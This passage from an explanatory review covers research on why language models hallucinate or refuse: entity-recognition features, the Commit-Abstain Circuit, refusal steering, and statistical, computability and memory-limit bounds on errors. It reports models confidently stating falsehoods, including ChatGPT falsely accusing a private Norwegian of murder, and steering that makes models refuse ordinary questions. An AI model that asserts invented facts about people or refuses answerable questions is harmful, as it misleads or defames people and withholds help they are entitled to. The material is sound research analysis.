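To find features that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They then scored each feature on the type of entity where it performed worst and chose those with the highest scores, which excluded features that worked only for films or only for songs. The best features were in the middle layers. One responds to known entities such as "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones such as "Wilson Brown" (a player who doesn't exist) and "Turquoise Submarine".

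The researchers then tested whether these features affect refusals, using 100 questions about unknown entities. To strengthen a feature, they added its direction d to the vector at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

new x = x + α × d

In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every question, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Strengthening a feature was a strong intervention, since the added vector was about twice as long as the one it was added to. When the researchers removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger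 Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. The same features also affect the chat model's refusals, which suggests that chat training reused a distinction the model had already learned. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also reduced the attention that the extraction heads gave to the entity's name, even for known entities. A signal that a name is unfamiliar can therefore both promote a refusal and weaken the last step of recall.

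However, these features respond to the entity, not to the particular fact. A model can store many facts about Marie Curie but not her supervisor's name. Curie's name would still activate the known-entity feature, and nothing in this mechanism would favour a refusal. The mechanism therefore offers little protection against false links between famous people.

A different feature might help with such questions. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active on the tokens just before wrong answers than on those before right ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the feature is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, it responds to passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

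### A default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. They traced how the model's features influence one another to produce an output. By default, the model declines to answer factual questions. A question about something it has learned activates features that inhibit this default, so the model can answer (VentureBeat, *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*).

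The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model cannot recall the relevant facts. Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper by a researcher whose name appears often in the training text but whose paper titles appear rarely. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, but the model cannot recall a title, so it gives a plausible one, perhaps that of a famous paper in the same field by someone else.

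If this account is right, models should give false answers most often about entities that are familiar enough to suppress the refusal but whose details appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. The account might also help explain why models in Jung and Gonen's test sometimes explained invented terms assembled from pieces of real names, since the pieces may be familiar.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

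The work on familiar names does not show how a network weighs a signal to refuse against everything that favours an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in one collection have no definite answer, while those in the other two depend on a passage or document that lacks the necessary information. Most of the test therefore concerns gaps in the context, not in parametric memory.

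Just before a model writes the first token of its response, it has a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all the rest. They then defined the *commit-abstain margin* for a question x:

Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_a(x)

Here z_c is the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer, and z_a is the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. A margin Δ of zero or more favours answering. The top answer token is e^Δ times as probable as the top abstention token. On one question with no definite answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top answer token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstention token.

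The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, the margin favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

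*Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. The model clearly represents internally whether a question is answerable, but this representation is separate from its tendency to abstain.

To locate the source of the gap, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that each layer adds its output to the running vector. The margin is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each attention head and each MLP, plus a small remainder κ:

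Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

They gave each of these components an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to push every setting up and, in a separate run, to push every setting down. Most settings moved in the direction they were pushed. The few components whose settings did not move that way make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

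The margin in favour of answering consistently rose over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model correctly abstained, the margin then fell sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to make the model abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the components by strengthening their outputs up to three times. The table compares the results with the models' normal behaviour and with an abstention policy they built. They report the first three rows in full. The last figure is calculated from their accuracy figures, assuming that half the test questions were answerable, which fits the rest of the data.

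| Condition | Answerable questions on which the model abstained | Unanswerable questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment components strengthened | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention components strengthened | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Separate abstention policy | 12.7% | about 25% |

Strengthening the abstention components removed about 10 false answers per hundred unanswerable questions but added almost as many needless abstentions per hundred answerable ones. The models abstained more often but did not get better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

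Strengthening the commitment components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but strengthening the abstention components even a thousandfold did not prevent answers to a substantial share of unanswerable ones. This is the main evidence that the late signals are too weak to overturn the earlier ones, and that timing is not the only problem.

The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. When the researchers removed the commitment components, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). If these components only promoted answers, removing them should have made the models abstain more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, which collapses without them. Early commitment followed by late correction is therefore a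 simplified description of the process.

### Using the circuit to improve abstention

The abstention policy is a small separate network that takes the contributions of the circuit's components as input before the model responds. It estimates the probability that the question is answerable and makes the model abstain if that probability is below a threshold. The language model itself doesn't change. Averaged over the ten models and three collections, the policy made the right choice on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for a rule based on the sign of the margin.

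This gain depends on which components the network reads. A network of the same design that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit scored 69.4%, practically the same as the margin. But an existing detector that reads whole internal vectors scored about 79%, roughly two points below the network that reads the circuit, so much of the useful information is available without identifying the circuit.

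The table also shows that the policy reduced needless abstentions by about 19 per hundred answerable questions, but false answers by only about 5 per hundred unanswerable ones. The policy mainly restored answers that the models had wrongly withheld. It made the models more useful, but reduced false statements less than the 12.2-point gain suggests.

The policy also worked on two collections of questions it hadn't been trained on, with an average gain over the margin of 6.9 points. For two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion weights, the researchers located each model's circuit and trained a new policy for it. The gain on the same two collections was 6.3 points.

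Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions. A model that wrongly replied "Becquerel" to "Who supervised Marie Curie's doctorate?" would have made the correct choice by their measure, because the question is answerable.

### Refusals and false answers in three small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that have an answer the model may not have learned. His 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Some concern well-known facts, some concern obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and the rest concern events after the training data ended. One obscure question was who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, confidently named another actor.

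Qwen3-1.7B gave 30% correct answers, 51% wrong answers and 19% refusals. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all opened with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. It answered about two thirds of the obscure questions wrongly and never refused one. It seems to have refused because a question contained a recent date, not because it lacked the fact.

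Kazei trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal vector whether the model was about to refuse or give a wrong answer. The wording of a question can be enough to predict this, for instance when it names a recent year, so he compared each probe with classifiers that had only the question's text and category. The probe was more accurate by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. So in the first two models, the internal vector contains a sign of an upcoming refusal that isn't available from the question.

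This sign affects how a response opens more than whether the model refuses. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's vector towards refusal on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. With a push nearly as large as the vector, 97% of the responses opened with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. The rest began cautiously and then stated an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its vector, gave about the same result.

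The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct. If the model had stored the facts but refused to give them, the push should have produced correct answers. The direction controls how a response opens, and the rest depends on the facts available to the model.

Kazei then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that mark each outcome. One feature was active in every refusal and promoted the word "As", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff". He found no comparable feature for wrong answers among all 32,768. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. He thinks this model confabulates by using its ordinary process for answering when the fact is missing, rather than by entering a distinct internal state.

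Kazei did not find the marker, but searched for it in only one model, at one layer, with an autoencoder that captured about half of the variation in the model's vectors. A marker could exist elsewhere or be spread across many features.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In Gemma 2 9B, they report that a small group of features accounts for most of the internal difference between false and factual statements. But they then rank features by how much each one favours the wrong token over the correct one:

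C = s × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here s is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and the two u vectors convert the model's internal vector into scores for the wrong and correct tokens. A feature for radioactivity could score highly if it favoured "Becquerel" over "Lippmann", although it would be just as active in many true sentences. A few features could therefore contribute most to particular errors without any of them being a general sign of confabulation. The score is also calculated only from the model's weights and activations, so to confirm that a feature causes an error, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the answer changed.

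Kazei's results also suggest that models differ in whether they refuse or answer by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 refuse by default, and a familiar name suppresses the refusal. Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only when triggered by something such as a recent date. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to the first pattern, since it refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly. ChatGPT falsely accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, of murder. A model that answers by default could more easily invent such a story, whereas a default refusal should have protected him. It is unknown which pattern that version of ChatGPT followed.

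### What tests on small models establish about large ones

If changing part of a network changes its answers, that part matters in that network. Running this test requires access to the model's internal computations, which outside researchers have for open models but not for most leading commercial ones. There is therefore less evidence from larger models, and most of it comes from other methods.

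Some of the findings extend beyond the smallest models. The link between linear relations and false answers appeared in a model with 123 billion weights, and the abstention policy helped one with 35 billion. Anthropic's researchers used a different method from Ferrando and colleagues and found a similar role for familiar names in a commercial model. Together, these results make it plausible that large models also recognise names separately from recalling facts, and sometimes answer despite internal signs that they shouldn't.

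These studies don't show how strong the effects are in a current leading model. Ferrando and colleagues' interventions were already less effective in a model with 9 billion weights than in one with 2 billion. The mechanisms may also be in different places in a leading model, and even within one model, evidence about location can be misleading. Geva and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed a stored fact by editing weights far from where other methods had located it.

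How a model was trained may matter more than its size. Kazei tested, on questions about entities of varying popularity, how much a model's internal vector improved predictions of whether its answer would be right, compared with predictions from the question alone. The improvement was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen3-4B. He notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. If training has this much influence, a mechanism found in one company's small model may be weak evidence of how another company's large model works.

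Nguyen and colleagues and Kazei both measured a model's state just before its first token, and Kazei switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, that state was a good predictor of whether the model would answer or abstain. But a reasoning model's first token usually begins its reasoning, and it may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It can propose Becquerel, reconsider and settle on Lippmann, or do the reverse. To find out why such a model finally answers or abstains, researchers would have to repeat these measurements throughout the reasoning, up to the start of the answer.

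## The statistical argument that some errors are unavoidable

Experiments on particular models may not carry over to others, but a mathematical argument about pre-training is more general because it assumes nothing about a model's size or design. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model that closely matches the statistics of its training text must produce some kinds of false statement, even if the text contains none. OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, released an earlier version in September 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

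The earlier version opens with the birthday of its co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, which is the kind of fact the proof covers. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

The proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible texts a model could write into valid texts, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. A classifier then labels texts as valid or errors. Half of its test examples come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. A classifier that guesses gets about half of them wrong.

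Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They then prove that

generative error ≥ 2 × misclassification error − |V|/|E| − δ

- Generative error is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- Misclassification error is the share of test examples that the classifier labels wrongly.
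- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training data.

Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone it has never encountered and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification error is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

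The general proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately:

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the generative error as to the misclassification error.
2. Below the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are valid texts that it labels errors. Training text supplies half of the test, so doubling the share of these mistakes gives the probability that a training text falls below the threshold.
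3. The model writes texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in training, with a difference of δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.
4. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pre-training should make it small. Suppose texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training data but only 60% of what the model writes. Raising the probabilities of all those texts by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would make the training data more probable overall. Pre-training adjusts the model to make that data more probable, so it tends to close such gaps. But a small δ does not show that the model knows the facts, since the model that gave every date the same probability had a δ of zero.

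### From unseen facts to facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to *arbitrary facts*, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. People's birthdays nearly fit this definition.

If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model's output can't depend on the true date. However the classifier labels the possible dates, it will on average be wrong half the time on questions about that person. The theorem doubles this error rate to get a lower bound on the generative error, which is 100% for these questions. Across all questions, the generative error is therefore at least the probability that a question concerns a fact missing from the training text, apart from the correction terms.

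The *Good-Turing estimate*, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the facts in the training data to estimate the total probability of the facts missing from it. Suppose we set aside one of the N training examples and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. It will be absent only if it is a singleton, a fact that appears exactly once in the data. If we repeat this for every example, the share whose facts are absent from the rest is the number of singletons divided by N. This singleton rate, s, estimates the chance that the next example will state a fact the model hasn't seen.

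The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

generative error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The third term accounts for random variation in which facts the training text includes.

Suppose a training text states 1,000 birthday facts, 200 of which appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%, so a calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This example only illustrates the proportions, because with N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, which makes the bound meaningless. With a billion examples and the same singleton rate, the third term falls to about 0.005, and the bound is about 19% if δ is zero.

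The 1,000 facts are mentions, not people. If the other 800 mentions covered 100 celebrities eight times each, the text would give the birthdays of 300 people. Two thirds of them would be singletons, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The 20% figure also applies only when users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

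The model also doesn't have to get the singletons themselves wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even facts it saw only once. It makes errors only on questions whose answers never appeared, where it either abstains or picks an answer at random. For large N, its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the lower bound by much.

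Nearly all national capitals appear many times in the training text. Their singleton rate is therefore close to zero, and so is the lower bound on errors. A model could still name the wrong capital, but the error would have another cause.

By the same reasoning, models should rarely invent publications, since authors' websites, journals and later papers all repeat the titles. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version of the theorem, concluded that pre-training gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, including references. Yet models were already notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Hron and colleagues' models also misstated some facts they had been trained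 on at least 20 times. The singleton rate is therefore a minimum for the error rate, which can be much higher.

### A test with film records

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also got worse as the singleton rate rose, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

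Such a model can easily combine true records into a false one. Suppose one record lists Timothée Chalamet and Zendaya in *Dune: Part Two*, and another lists Tom Holland and Zendaya in *Spider-Man: No Way Home*. The model chooses the film from the co-star alone, so it can put Chalamet in the Spider-Man film. It makes this error because it looks back only one item, not because it lacks a fact. Miao and Kearns report that models that looked back further made fewer errors, though the errors still rose with the singleton rate.

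Miao and Kearns then deliberately made calibration worse. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an old and small language model, on invented biographies, and late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and false statements fell by roughly 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Worse calibration can therefore accompany fewer false statements, but it doesn't always.

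### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors. Real training text contains many, and a model can repeat them, which should raise the error rate.

A model can avoid false statements by giving up calibration. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions and responds "I don't know" to the rest, and later training makes the model say "I don't know" every time. The classifier accepts only that response and rejects every correct answer, so its misclassification error is 0.45. The model abstains 100% of the time, compared with 10% in the training text, so δ is 0.9. The bound is 2 × 0.45 − |V|/|E| − 0.9, which is below zero, consistent with the model never stating anything false.

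The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. In OpenAI's version, hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have had only pre-training. That version reproduces a 2023 chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and adds that models may become less well calibrated afterwards. The low hallucination rates of some current models on AA-Omniscience therefore don't contradict the proof.

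A model can't avoid errors just by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how often a model makes statements absent from its training text, whether or not it is calibrated. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand and 10% of a model's statements are new. On average, 9.99% of its statements will be false. More training text doesn't help unless it reduces the share of new statements. In this setting, a model can avoid errors only by making no new statements, a much stricter requirement than giving up calibration.

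### Whether false relations fit the "no pattern" model

The assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true suits birthdays better than relations between people. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, relax it for science, where known facts make some new claims more plausible than others. They define a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If a model draws statements from this frontier, then

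α/(1 − α) ≤ expected true statements / expected false statements ≤ β/(1 − β)

Curie's doctoral supervisor would fit this description if the training text had never named him. Suppose other facts about her career left five equally likely candidates. Then α and β are both 0.2, and we would expect the model to be wrong 80% of the time, compared with 99.73% for an unseen birthday.

Partial patterns therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more believable. The four wrong candidates would all be physicists from the right time and place, and Becquerel could easily be one of them.

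Uzunoglu and colleagues found some experimental support for their version of the theory. They fine-tuned language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects, then tested them on results published after the models' original training. Models fine-tuned on data with more singletons found more of the correct answers. So a high singleton rate can accompany more new true statements as well as more false ones, depending on how much of a pattern there is to learn.

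Many false relations concern facts that do appear in the training text. Several public pages name Lippmann as Curie's supervisor, so the fact is probably not a singleton in a large training text, and the singleton bound can't explain why a model would answer "Becquerel". A better explanation is the other cause that Kalai and colleagues discuss, a poor model. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart. If they are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

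When common facts overshadow rare ones, the effect could be similar. Suppose a model ignored the word "supervised", and questions about Curie's fellow prize-winner were five times as common as questions about her supervisor. The model would make the fewest errors by always answering "Becquerel". It would be wrong one time in six, always on questions about the supervisor. This is an extreme case, because a real model gives the word some weight.

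The theorem's general bound covers these errors too, because a model that can't separate two questions will also misclassify their answers. But to calculate the bound for a real model, researchers would have to measure its misclassification error over all plausible texts. So for relations, the theorem helps explain why errors occur but gives no usable estimate of how many to expect.

### The argument from computability

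A separate argument concerns what any computer program can do, however much it has learned. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each possible question, and count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Their proof uses *diagonalisation*, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

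The proof lists all the models in some set, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. The table shows the method for three models.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

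The correct answer to the first question is the opposite of Model A's answer, the correct answer to the second is the opposite of Model B's, and the correct answer to the third is the opposite of Model C's. The same procedure works for an endless list of models if a program can generate the list, so every model on it gets at least one answer wrong.

A small change to the proof gives every listed model infinitely many errors. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The tenth model is then wrong about the tenth question and every later one. The proof also works for a list of one model, so for any model there is some set of correct answers that it fails to match.

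*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the diagonal argument, but its proof of infinitely many errors has a slip. The proof selects a model for question k with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. The paper also uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this for every case. If a model that always answered yes or no made only finitely many mistakes on it, someone could correct them with a table and solve the problem, so the model must make infinitely many.

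These proofs are much less relevant to false links between entities than the statistical theorem. The diagonal argument constructs correct answers that contradict the models' answers and have no connection with real people or events. The birthdays and doctoral supervisors of everyone who has ever lived form a finite list, which a program could store in a table. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that their work doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

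A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never make a mistake in use. Suppose each question on an endless list is half as likely to come up as the one before. A model that answered the first 20 correctly and all the others incorrectly would make a mistake about once in a million questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the computability result but argue that it can't explain the errors seen in practice.

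### Abstaining outside a fixed set of questions

Neither argument rules out a system that never states anything false. OpenAI describes one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and responds "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate, so all its answers are correct as long as the database is.

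This system avoids the statistical bound because it abstains far more often than ordinary text does, which makes it badly calibrated. The diagonal argument still shows that it can't answer every question correctly, but it can abstain without stating a falsehood. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers. Their proof shows only that a model will be wrong for some possible set of correct answers if it answers questions beyond its training data.

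The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well it could have guessed. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and can either guess or abstain on the other 200. The table uses the earlier examples of 365 possible birthdays and five possible supervisors.

| Type of question | Wrong answers avoided by abstaining | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
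| Birthdays | More than 199 | Fewer than 1 |
| Doctoral supervisors | 160 | 40 |

A model that declines to answer questions about birthdays loses almost no right answers. For supervisors, it loses one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoids, which is still worthwhile if users are likely to believe what they read. Abstaining loses far more on tasks with strong patterns, such as translating a new sentence or summarising a new document, where a model can usually produce a good response that nobody has written before. A system limited to a fixed set of questions can't do these tasks at all. OpenAI cites two theoretical studies that found a similar trade-off. For many classes of language, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or leave out part of the valid range.

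A useful chatbot would therefore have to abstain when asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data, but still translate sentences that weren't in it. It would need a reliable internal signal of which questions it can answer, and the open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested had only an imperfect one. Kalai and colleagues add that developers have little reason to improve this signal while most benchmarks reward only right answers.

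## What finite memory implies for errors and for larger models

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some record of which facts it has learned, and that record takes up memory. That memory is finite because every model has a fixed number of weights. Several papers from 2026 argue that this limit alone can make a model state falsehoods confidently, even if it has seen every relevant fact. Other work argues that any memory organised by meaning will confuse related items, however large it grows.

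### Telling true claims from false ones

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies random facts, such as phone numbers, that no pattern predicts. The model sees every true claim during training and later only has to recognise them; any claim it hasn't seen is false. Because no fact is missing from the training text, the singleton bound doesn't apply, and a model with unlimited memory would make no errors.

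Software engineers face the same problem when they need to check quickly whether an item is on a long list. They often use a *Bloom filter* or one of its relatives, which store much less than the full list. In a simple filter of this kind, each listed item has a slot containing a short code calculated from the item. To check an item, the software finds the matching slot, calculates the item's code and compares the two codes. Listed items always pass, but with a 10-bit code, about one in 1,024 unlisted items also passes by chance.

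A cleverer design can't do much better. If the list is a tiny share of all possible items, a filter that accepts every listed item and a share ε of the others needs at least

log₂(1/ε) bits per listed item

Ten bits per fact therefore allow an error rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, if there are 10,000 plausible false claims for every true one, the filter accepts about ten false claims for each fact.

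Guo and Li show that the memory needed to remove every such error grows without limit as the number of possible claims does. For any fixed number of claims, however, it is modest. An exact list takes about 15 bits per fact when there are 10,000 false claims per fact, and about 21 bits when there are a million. Because the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, a model with enough room for each fact could avoid all these errors.

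### Why some false claims get full confidence

A filter answers yes or no, whereas a language model can be more or less confident. Guo and Li's main result is a *rate-distortion theorem*, which gives the least memory that can keep errors within a chosen limit:

minimum memory per fact = KL(μ_true ‖ μ_false)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the distributions of the model's confidence scores on true and false claims, for whichever pair meets the error limits with the least memory. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It takes the ratio of each score's frequency among true claims to its frequency among false ones, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the true claims. In the filter, every true claim scores 1, and so does a share ε of the false ones. A score of 1 is therefore 1/ε times as common among true claims as among false ones, which gives log₂(1/ε)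 again.

Guo and Li then apply the theorem to a common training penalty. A model that gives a claim a confidence of x pays −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Under this penalty, the best use of limited memory gives every true claim the same high confidence. Most false claims get a confidence of zero, but a fraction q get exactly the same score as the facts, where

memory per fact = log₂(1/q)

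A model saves memory on a false claim only by giving it the same score as the facts, because it then stores nothing that separates them. Giving doubtful claims a middling score would not save memory. If some false claims scored 0.4 and no true claim did, that score would identify them as false just as clearly as a zero, and the model would incur a penalty for the higher score. When false claims share the facts' score, no threshold on the score can remove them without also removing the facts.

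If the memory stays the same, a heavier penalty for false claims lowers the model's confidence in everything it accepts, true or false, but doesn't change q. With 10 bits per fact, about 0.1% of false claims still score as high as the facts.

Abstaining does change the result, because the conclusion depends on the logarithmic penalty. That penalty is infinite for a true claim with a confidence of zero, so the best model never gives up on a fact. If rejecting a fact carried only a fixed cost, a model could reject some facts and spend its memory on the rest. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a limit for this case:

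β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α)) / α)

A model accepts a share α of true claims and a share β of false ones. R is its memory per fact in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). The table applies the formula to a memory of 10 bits per fact.

| True claims accepted | Minimum rate of accepting false claims |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 75% | 1 in 22,000 |
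| 50% | 1 in 4 million |

A model that declined a quarter of what it had learned could accept about a twentieth as many false claims. Guo and Li describe a filter that comes arbitrarily close to such limits, so this is possible in principle. Their claim that limited memory favours confident errors over forgetting therefore holds for models trained or scored with the logarithmic penalty, but not for every way of weighing mistakes.

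### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers that they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. There are about 1.7 × 10²¹ such strings, so nearly all are false. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 weights and stored close to 2 bits per weight. A network with one weight per fact would therefore store about 2 bits per fact. At that level, the formula predicts that a quarter of false strings will score the same as the facts.

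As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as true ones, but the scores were more spread out than in the theory. Separating the scores of true and false strings took about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same errors.

When the researchers weighted the true strings more heavily in training, the networks accepted many more false ones and stored less information per fact. Extra weight on rejecting false claims may therefore help in practice, because it can result in more memory being used for the task, although it doesn't change the limit at a fixed amount of memory.

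Another experiment used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained model with 2 billion weights. LoRA leaves a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The model had to learn 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or the ISBNs of real books. The false ISBNs began with genuine publishers' codes, so the model couldn't reject them by their form.

Across twelve runs, the results were 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum, and the real ISBNs were no easier than the random numbers. Pre-training sped up learning but didn't improve the final trade-off between memory and errors. However, the models in both tests only judged single strings. A chatbot also has to find an answer among many candidates, and the facts it uses have far more structure than a random number.

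### Storing a few facts well or many badly

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate errors on facts a model has seen from guesses about facts it hasn't. There are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to M of them, stores at most B bits about those answers, and must answer every question. Its error rate is then at least

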